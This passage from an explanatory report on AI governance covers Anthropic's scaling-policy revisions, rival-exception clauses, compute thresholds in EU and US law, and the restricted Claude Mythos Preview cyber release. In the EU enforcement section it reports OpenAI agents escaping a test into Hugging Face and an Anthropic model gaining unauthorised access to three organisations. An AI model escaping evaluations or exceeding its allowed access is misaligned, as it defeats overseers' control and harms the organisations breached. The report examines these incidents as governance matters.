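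By July 2026 Anthropic had revised version 3.0 four times. In April it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the two above, and described that revision's changes as mostly clarifications. Later that month it gave the Trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. It lowered the level of damage from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable or worse, but raised the capability required of the model from significantly helping a team to standing in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. It is hard to say which version of the threshold a model would reach first. In July Anthropic reduced the staff who must see a fully unredacted Risk Report from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people, and required itself to disclose when it redacts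 the public version. None of the four revisions restored a promise to pause unilaterally.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic described the difficulty as a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while others continue without them, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. The world could end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledged this hadn't yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

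Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the change also described difficulties that would exist even without rivals. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, though the results didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Some of the safeguards it might one day need were also not achievable. RAND considers Security Level 5, which is meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable intelligence services, impossible at present and likely to require government help.

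Holden Karnofsky, whose tripwire example appeared earlier, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewriting. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights against states by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it to a similar degree. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have badly harmed the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. His account is first-hand evidence for the mechanism GovAI identified, in which a test becomes less reliable because its result could trigger something harmful to the company. Karnofsky also has a stake in the outcome. He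 disclosed in an earlier post, *We're Not Ready*, that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in the company through her.

Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon that same month over limits on the military's use of its models, but the dispute is unlikely to have produced the change. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year and wished it had come sooner. Neither his account nor the announcement gives the dispute as a reason, though these insider accounts can't rule out that it affected the publication date. The announcement blames politics only in general terms, saying that policymakers had put competitiveness and growth first and that safety had gained little traction at the federal level. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's long critique of the rewrite, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi, 2026), mentions the dispute only to credit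 Anthropic with standing up for what it believed in.

### A broken promise?

Mowshowitz's main complaint is that people relied on the promise. He quotes a public comment in which Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a commitment the company couldn't later back out of. When a critic wrote that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. Hubinger has since maintained that he meant only that the conditions were clear, not that they would never change. Karnofsky admits that readers could easily take the policy for a binding commitment, and holds Anthropic responsible for that impression.

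The escape clause is a partial defence because it shows that the promise was conditional in principle, and it made researchers at GovAI less alarmed by the change. But the 2024 clause covered a rival that had passed, or was about to pass, Anthropic's thresholds. It didn't prepare anyone for a policy that lets Anthropic cross them first.

Few of these critics want Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wants the company held to account. Mowshowitz is concerned about the damage to future agreements, both between companies and between governments. In the previous section's game, cooperation could depend on p, the probability that one developer assigns to another being careful. When a leading developer publicly gives up the industry's most prominent promise of restraint, everyone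 has a reason to lower p.

Karnofsky replies that p should have been low already. He doesn't believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, and thinks a company with little interest in safety would drop its promise as soon as keeping it became burdensome. He considers a principled revision in advance less harmful than such a reversal. GovAI compares honouring the promise, keeping it but later invoking the escape clause, and dropping it openly. It prefers the last, because the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding.

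This defence concedes that the pledge would have failed when it was most needed. The remaining dispute is over how much would have been lost. GovAI had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause, but points out that a real pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously and could have moved others to act. A Risk Report that finds the danger unacceptable but defends going ahead will have no such effect. Karnofsky expects that while the evidence remains ambiguous, outsiders would see a lone pause as a false alarm. Anthropic's experience with biological risk supports him. It adopted ASL-3 in May 2025 and more than nine months later still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A clear and public demonstration of danger would favour GovAI's view, and Karnofsky allows that a unilateral pause might then be the best option, but he objects to promising one beforehand.

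One weakness of the argument that a lone pause lets the least careful developer set the pace is that any developer can use it. It gives a company a reason to continue as long as the company believes that someone close behind is worse, and most companies can find such a competitor. Karnofsky also thinks that some companies near the frontier would see a pause as an opportunity. If so, Anthropic's example would not have slowed them, but they would also be unlikely to provide the strong evidence of safety that could trigger Anthropic's second promise to delay.

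The old policy changed what Anthropic built. Karnofsky credits it with making the company's models more resistant to jailbreaks for the most dangerous uses than they would otherwise have been, because the work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities. He is less sure about its effect on security, where it focused effort on protecting model weights and may have drawn effort away from duller, more general fixes. He believes the pressure came mostly from a public goal backed by the leadership, and less from the threat of a pause. If he is right, the Roadmap can have the same effect. Mowshowitz doubts it, and has promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost. Its delay to training later in 2026 is a first test.

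### What other developers allow themselves

Exceptions for rivals have existed as long as the frameworks. METR, which developed the idea of such policies with Karnofsky in 2023, suggested one in its original proposal. The exceptions differ in what a rival must do to trigger them and what the company must do in return.

| Text | What must happen first | What the company owes in return |
|---|---|---|
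| METR's proposal, 2023 | Others' scaling poses an unacceptable risk, and other ways of preventing it have failed | Tell staff, board and state authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe |
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as reckless scaling by a clearly bad actor | No specific duty in the clause as GovAI reports it |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for US regulation |
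| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Meet three conditions, described below |
| Anthropic, from February 2026 | Nothing, unless Anthropic has a clear lead or all close rivals are demonstrably careful | Explain the decision in a Risk Report, with board and Trust approval if rivals are a major reason |

OpenAI's clause allows the company to adjust its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

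These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's were in 2024 because they include a floor, but the floor depends on the rival's safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 in 100 attempts at misuse, and that a rival releases an equally capable model that stops 50. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 60, arguing that anyone it turns away will go to the rival. Every developer with the same clause could settle just above the weakest developer's safeguards and truthfully claim to have added little to the danger. Stelling and her co-authors had this kind of collective weakening in mind when they criticised frameworks that measure risk against competitors.

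Google DeepMind says more generally that it expects its framework's measures to protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection" (quoted in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). The statement is about how much the measures can achieve, but it also gives a company a reason not to adopt them alone. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues were still using the April 2025 text of OpenAI's framework and the September 2025 text of Google DeepMind's.

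Anterola and colleagues argue that the thresholds used by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic differ too much for outsiders to establish whose safeguards are weaker, a comparison that a clause like OpenAI's requires. In cybersecurity, OpenAI has two thresholds, defined by what a model can do. Google DeepMind has one, defined by the additional harm a model would cause. Anthropic has none. In 2025 it listed cyberattacks as a capability still under assessment, and it dropped the category in version 3.0 of its framework. A company can therefore adopt a weaker trigger while claiming commitments similar to its competitors'. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum with a shared way of measuring it, though they found the evidence on biological risks too limited to set a number.

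Only six of the twelve policies METR compared in December 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite, provided for halting both deployment and development: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, Naver and xAI provided only for halting deployment, Magic and NVIDIA only for halting development, and Cohere for neither. The count overstates how firm these commitments are. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including pauses, and often leave it unclear who makes the final decision.

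### Has there been a race to the top?

Anthropic's case for building dangerous technology rests partly on its influence over competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces then push others to copy it. His main example is recruitment. Many candidates join Anthropic because of such a practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in it.

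The mechanism is plausible, since companies compete hard for researchers. But Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, and he is defending his own strategy. He grants that commercial competition can also drive a race to the bottom, and that Anthropic does more to raise other companies' standards when it leads, even though its lead speeds up the whole field.

Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks and to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it; four more joined later. It is hard to establish how much of this was due to Anthropic's example. METR was promoting the idea to developers in 2023, and governments organised the Seoul commitments. Recruitment, customers and the prospect of regulation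 also gave companies reasons to adopt frameworks.

California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frameworks from frontier developers. Karnofsky observes that lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do than what none of them does. In his view, lawmakers have come nowhere near mandating ambitious safeguards or pauses under set conditions. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The penalty may also encourage companies to promise less. Anthropic now addresses its legal duties in a separate compliance framework.

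Stelling and colleagues' grades are a more direct test, because in a race to the top companies should copy one another's best practices. The companies had done little of this by the end of 2025. The gap was widest in governance, where the median company scored 20 per cent and the best practice on offer scored 75. Governance should also be the easiest area to copy, because neither appointing an executive responsible for risk nor having internal auditors check safety decisions requires a scientific breakthrough, and other industries have done both for decades. Yet the median score for a risk executive was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The grades cover published commitments, so they may miss good practice that a company hasn't written down, and they predate version 3.0.

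In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic included a small race to the top. If it has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, and it could match that safeguard at comparable or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, though it won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime. This fits the record so far. Competition has helped to spread documents, classifiers and reports, which take a developer little time, but Anthropic has dropped its pause promise, the leading example of a commitment that would have taken a great deal of time.

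### Time for testing

Competition could also weaken evaluations by leaving less time for them. The policy texts show that testers struggled to keep up, but not that competition was the cause. In 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months of accumulated improvements to six, explaining that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. The change gave testers more time for each assessment but allowed longer gaps between assessments.

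Laboratory studies of biological risk take so long that Anthropic has more powerful models by the time one is complete, so the result describes a model that is no longer the most dangerous. A fast developer with no competitors would have the same problem. Attributing shorter testing to a race would require knowing how many days testers had with each successive model, and whether that number fell when a rival's release was near.

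## Compute thresholds in European and American law

A developer can rewrite its own framework, but not a statute, when competition makes the rules inconvenient. Legislators in Europe and the United States have made some of the practices in those frameworks compulsory, and they use training compute to decide which developers must follow them.

### What crossing a line triggers

| Law | Compute line | Other conditions | Main duties | Dates |
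|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | None | Report training activity, security measures and red-team results to the federal government | October 2023 to January 2025, when President Trump revoked it |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The model is on the EU market | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
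| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year, for the fullest duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents | From 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue above $500 million | Similar to California's, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents | From 1 January 2027 |

Illinois' SB 315 also combines compute with revenue, and adds an independent audit requirement. The American thresholds are ten times the European one, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP triggers extra duties in Europe but falls below California's threshold. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the revoked federal order also required reports on computing clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had networking above 100 gigabits per second.

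California requires any developer that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP to publish a report when it releases the model and to tell the state about any critical safety incident within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a framework and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours.

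Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate a model's total compute before the main training run. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, with the estimate and an explanation of how it was calculated. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep tracking the total, because later training may raise it above the threshold.

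A model that crosses the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer can argue that its model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't win an exemption by citing its safeguards, since a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk.

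The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that only one of the criteria for doing so concerns compute. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biological model trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold.

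None of these laws caps training. A developer that has notified the Commission needs no permission to begin, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP brings the same duties as one of 2 × 10²⁵. Some treaty proposals would prohibit training above a set amount, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists such caps at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The European Union comes closest to such a restraint, because the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, but the developer can still train the model. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments that aligned the law with California's removed the prohibition.

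### DeepSeek-V3 and the European line

The standard estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) the model trains on. Each parameter is used in roughly six operations per token, about two when the model processes the token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four when the training procedure works backwards to correct the model's errors.

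DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. The Commission gives the formula for dense models, which use all their parameters every time. For a model like V3, P has to be the active parameters:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American ones. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the European threshold, but most of those operations never took place.

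The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* puts the H800's peak at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic and assumes that developers achieve between 15 and 35 per cent of it. DeepSeek would have needed to achieve 33 per cent to reach a total of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It used faster 8-bit arithmetic for much of the work, which could lower that figure to as little as about 17 per cent. Both percentages are plausible, so the two methods agree.

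Digital Magazin's *Neu* reports that the Austrian regulator RTR estimates Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3 405B. That is more than eleven times the estimate for V3. The law would presume that Llama 3 405B, but not V3, posed a systemic risk, even though DeepSeek's own tests put V3 ahead on most benchmarks.

But V3 was not necessarily exempt, because the Commission could have designated it. The calculation also covers only the first and largest stage of training, whereas the legal total includes later training and the compute used to generate private training data. Those would have had to add 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice what the main run used, to reach the threshold. This is unlikely, because DeepSeek reported spending very little on V3's later training. The estimate also doesn't show that V3 was cheap to develop. DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier research and failed experiments, which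 the European count also leaves out, and Epoch finds that final training runs account for a minority of developers' research compute. The calculation is not evidence that DeepSeek was trying to stay below the threshold, and it doesn't apply to DeepSeek's later models.

### Why a fixed number drifts

Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. After three years, 10²⁵ FLOP would be enough to reach a level of ability that once took 8 × 10²⁵. If the legal threshold stayed the same, the most dangerous model that could avoid the presumption would become more dangerous each year.

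As developers build larger models, the fixed threshold covers more of them. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, published in April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the following months. Many of these will be less capable than the leading models. Because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, the developers of these weaker models could try to rebut the presumption that they have such capabilities. A model that counted as high-impact in 2024 might not count in 2027, although it could do just as much damage.

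Recital 111 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes an "initial threshold" that should change as algorithms and hardware improve. The European Commission can adjust the threshold without new legislation. Experts and several EU governments have urged it to do so, but Bertuzzi reported that it had made no commitment. The Commission's *Article 51* page still listed the threshold as 10²⁵ on 27 July 2026, the day the first amendments to the Act took effect.

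Distillation transfers ability from one model to another without repeating most of the compute. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. If a developer generates ten trillion tokens with a model of V3's size and trains a new model on the best trillion, generating the text takes 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, all of this counts towards the new model's total, including the compute for the nine trillion discarded tokens, but the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the first model does not. If the text is publicly available, the compute used to generate it doesn't count either. A developer copying a competitor's closed model can't calculate the generation compute reliably because it doesn't know how large that model is. New York's 2025 bill addressed distillation directly by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the compute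 for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

Developers can also make a trained model more capable by using more compute when they run it, either to let it work on a problem for longer or to generate many attempts and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes and finds that none attaches a duty to this compute. A related gap concerns models that a company keeps for itself. The AI Act excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, but the Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a service for others. A laboratory that uses an unreleased model only to speed up its own research is hard to fit into either category, although such a model may matter more to a race than any model on sale.

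The last source of drift is that developers are shifting compute from pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, to post-training, in which they improve the model, often by rewarding it for solving problems. In the newsletter ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training used about 5 per cent of compute in early 2024 and is projected to use 55 per cent by late 2026, while pre-training's share falls from 67 per cent to 7.

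These percentages are shares of the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic, not proportions of a typical model's training. The two shares add up to 72 per cent at the start and 62 per cent at the end, which leaves room for other uses. The fall in pre-training's share does not mean that pre-training runs got smaller. If the two companies' total compute grew tenfold over the period, 7 per cent of the new total would be slightly more than 67 per cent of the old one.

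SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months the company's gains came from post-training alone.

Both the European and Californian counts include post-training, so this shift doesn't put compute outside the law. But it makes the total harder to predict before training begins, and that predictability was one of the main attractions of a compute threshold. The shift also matters when one company improves another's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the second company takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. When it can't find out or estimate that amount for a systemic-risk model, the guidelines substitute a third of 10²⁵. The company could then use about as much compute as DeepSeek used for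 V3's entire main run to modify a model already presumed to pose systemic risk, without counting as the provider of the modified model.

### Who competes under the rules

The AI Act applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A Chinese company that sells access in Europe, or uploads a model's weights for Europeans to download, has the same duties as an American one. A model with systemic risk is not exempt if it is released openly. If a developer clearly excludes the EU market and another company brings the model in as part of its own product, the second company becomes responsible.

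So the Act can reach companies from a rival state more easily than California's or New York's legislators can, but it can't reach that state's own projects or models that a developer keeps in its home country. It is also harder to enforce against open-weight models. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that once people have downloaded the weights, a developer can no longer monitor, update or withdraw those copies. A fine may still deter a company that wants European customers.

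The revenue conditions also leave a gap, because a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train far above 10²⁶ FLOP and still have no duty to publish a framework in California. This spares newcomers a burden that established companies can carry more easily, but it also exempts some developers that are trying to catch up. In the race experiment described earlier, players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe moves.

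A developer could also train just below a threshold. This makes little sense for a leading company, which would lose far more in capability than it saved in compliance costs. A follower planning a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP might willingly cut it by a sixth. The Commission's tolerance for error, which is 30 per cent of the reported estimate, would give it some help. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith may really have used 1.04 × 10²⁵. Designation is a safeguard against this, but only if the Commission notices the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither the European nor the American regime set up an independent technical means of checking reported compute, so it would be hard to tell whether developers are training just below the threshold.

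Equal duties don't necessarily slow a race between the companies subject to them. In the two-developer game above, suppose that compliance lowers each developer's payoff by 1, whether it is careful or fast. If the other developer is careful, going fast now yields 7 and being careful yields 5. If the other goes fast, the payoffs are 2 and 0, so both still race. The duties do prevent either developer from gaining by being the only one to skip the paperwork. To change the outcome, a law has to reduce the payoff from going fast more than the payoff from being careful, or require safeguards that take time to build.

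The AI Act could do this, because it requires developers to reduce the systemic risks they find and lets the Commission fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. California limits fines to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to need a framework.

### European enforcement since August 2026

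The first amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed many of its rules for high-risk uses of AI but left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce those duties by evaluating models itself, restricting their access to the market and imposing fines (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It began enforcement with a team of only 36 people (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

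The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets. One went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. The other concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. The systemic-risk classification, which the compute threshold supports, therefore helped determine which providers had to answer questions about safety.

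In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, spoke publicly about the safety requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links the requests to two incidents in the summer. OpenAI agents had broken out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

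Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely reason is the exclusion for models still in research and development, since the OpenAI agents escaped during an evaluation. But the Commission's guidelines apply the duty to manage systemic risk from the start of the main training run. If the exclusion applies, the Act will be weakest while a developer is racing to finish a model.

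By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also describes an open letter from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories want the Commission to go on to evaluations, market removal and fines if necessary, and to build the capacity to check what developers declare about their compute and test results.

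Neither Uuk nor Mätzler, writing on 2 December, mentions a fine or a model removed from the market. That is unsurprising after four months, particularly as the Commission prefers to start with informal talks. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission expects to use its formal powers when those talks fall short. So far the Act has compelled companies to explain themselves after something went wrong. There is no public evidence yet that it has made any company train or release a model more slowly.

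### A first filter or a poor proxy

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the best-known case for these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They want regulators to use compute as a first filter to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look, then use evaluations to determine which safeguards those models need. Developers can measure compute cheaply and estimate it before training ends, and the high cost of large runs keeps small companies and universities below the threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites a similar advantage, that regulators can require an audit before a training run starts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that evaluations can miss dangers nobody thought to test for, whereas counting operations doesn't require knowing what to look for.

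Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), doubts that compute tracks risk well enough to base thresholds on it. She gives examples of small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Aya 23, which has 8 billion parameters and beats the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, a model less than two years older. *Beyond Training* summarises her view of the link between compute and risk as "neither stable nor monotonic", meaning that it changes over time and more compute doesn't always bring more risk. Hooker recommends thresholds that are updated as the field changes and combined with other measures of risk.

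Heim and Koessler also call compute a crude proxy, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. They differ on how much harm a crude filter does. Catching a harmless model wastes some of the developer's effort on tests and paperwork, while the harm from missing a dangerous one depends on whether anyone else is examining it. Toh and Jain suggest that a large training run should always bring scrutiny, but a small one should not guarantee exemption. The AI Act works this way in principle, because the Commission can designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP. California and New York have no comparable way to cover a capable model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, such as V3.

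### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper. They would regulate each frontier AI company as a whole. A company might qualify by spending more than a set amount, such as $1 billion, on AI research and development in a year. Its duties would cover everything it did with powerful models, including security, internal use and research that never led to a product.

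This avoids several of the problems with counting FLOP. It doesn't matter whether a company spends its money on pre-training, post-training or letting a model work for longer, and the company can't avoid regulation by keeping one run below a threshold. It also fits Epoch's finding about research spending, since most of a developer's compute goes into work that a threshold on the final run leaves out. California and New York have partly adopted this approach with their revenue tests, but those tests apply only to developers that have trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. A spending test would be better than a revenue test at covering a rich laboratory with no customers.

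A spending test can miss a company that distils a competitor's model or modifies one that anyone can download. Such a company may acquire dangerous abilities for far less than $1 billion because somebody else paid for most of the work, and a compute test would miss it for the same reason. A spending test is also hard to apply to foreign developers, since a regulator would need their accounts, and a government laboratory is unlikely to publish any. A regulator could use both tests and keep the power to designate individual models, but this would make the law less predictable. Every version would also depend on figures from the developer, and a developer under pressure from rivals has a reason to underreport them.

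## Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because tests had shown how well it could attack software. Neither the law nor Anthropic's own framework required this. Version 3.0 of the framework, then six weeks old, had no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. The case is a good test of the claim that evaluations gain time, because the start of the restriction and most of the developments that weakened it have known dates.

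### What the tests found

Before the announcement on 7 April, Anthropic's researchers had spent several weeks using Mythos Preview to look for zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's developers don't know about. They found thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance.

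Maintainers can check whether a flaw in real software exists, and in both of these examples they have since issued a patch. Developers have no evidence this direct for biological weapons, where they rely on written questions and harmless substitutes.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) separately tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model had finished it before. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

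The simulation was easier than a real attack. The testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody defended the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it was inside them, but AISI couldn't say how well it would do against good defences.

In May the institute tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that the checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos Preview a month earlier.

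Ten attempts are too few to distinguish models with similar success rates. A score of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally able, a gap as large as 3 against 6 would still occur by chance more than a third of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which the April version never finished, is additional evidence that it had improved. GPT-5.5's score shows that it was comparable to the April model, but not that the two were equal.

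### Who got access, and what they did with it

Anthropic called its programme Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, as well as Google, which builds competing models. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. On 2 June it announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access.

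Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how Anthropic at first chose the recipients itself, and how organisations spent two months lobbying it for access. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* raises the objections that this arrangement leaves one private company with the means to attack almost any well-known software and gives spies and criminals a much stronger reason to steal the model's weights. The independent developer Simon Willison (2026) still thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

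The partners found flaws much faster than anyone could repair them. Anthropic reported in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. The model rated 6,202 flaws in these projects as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed 1,094 as serious, but Anthropic had reported only about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers. The maintainers had patched 75 of these, or 14 per cent, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

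The figure is low partly because the programme was only 45 days old, and by convention maintainers have 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw. There were also too few people to check reports and write repairs. Companies that used Claude Opus 4.7, an ordinary commercial model, to fix their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Lack of privileged access to a stronger model was therefore not the main obstacle for many defenders. Three security organisations wrote in a joint report, quoted by CyberScoop, that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

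### How long the head start lasted

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, but it has classifiers that block most cybersecurity requests. The release ended the defenders' head start only over any attackers who can get past these classifiers.

| Event that could end the head start | Date | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
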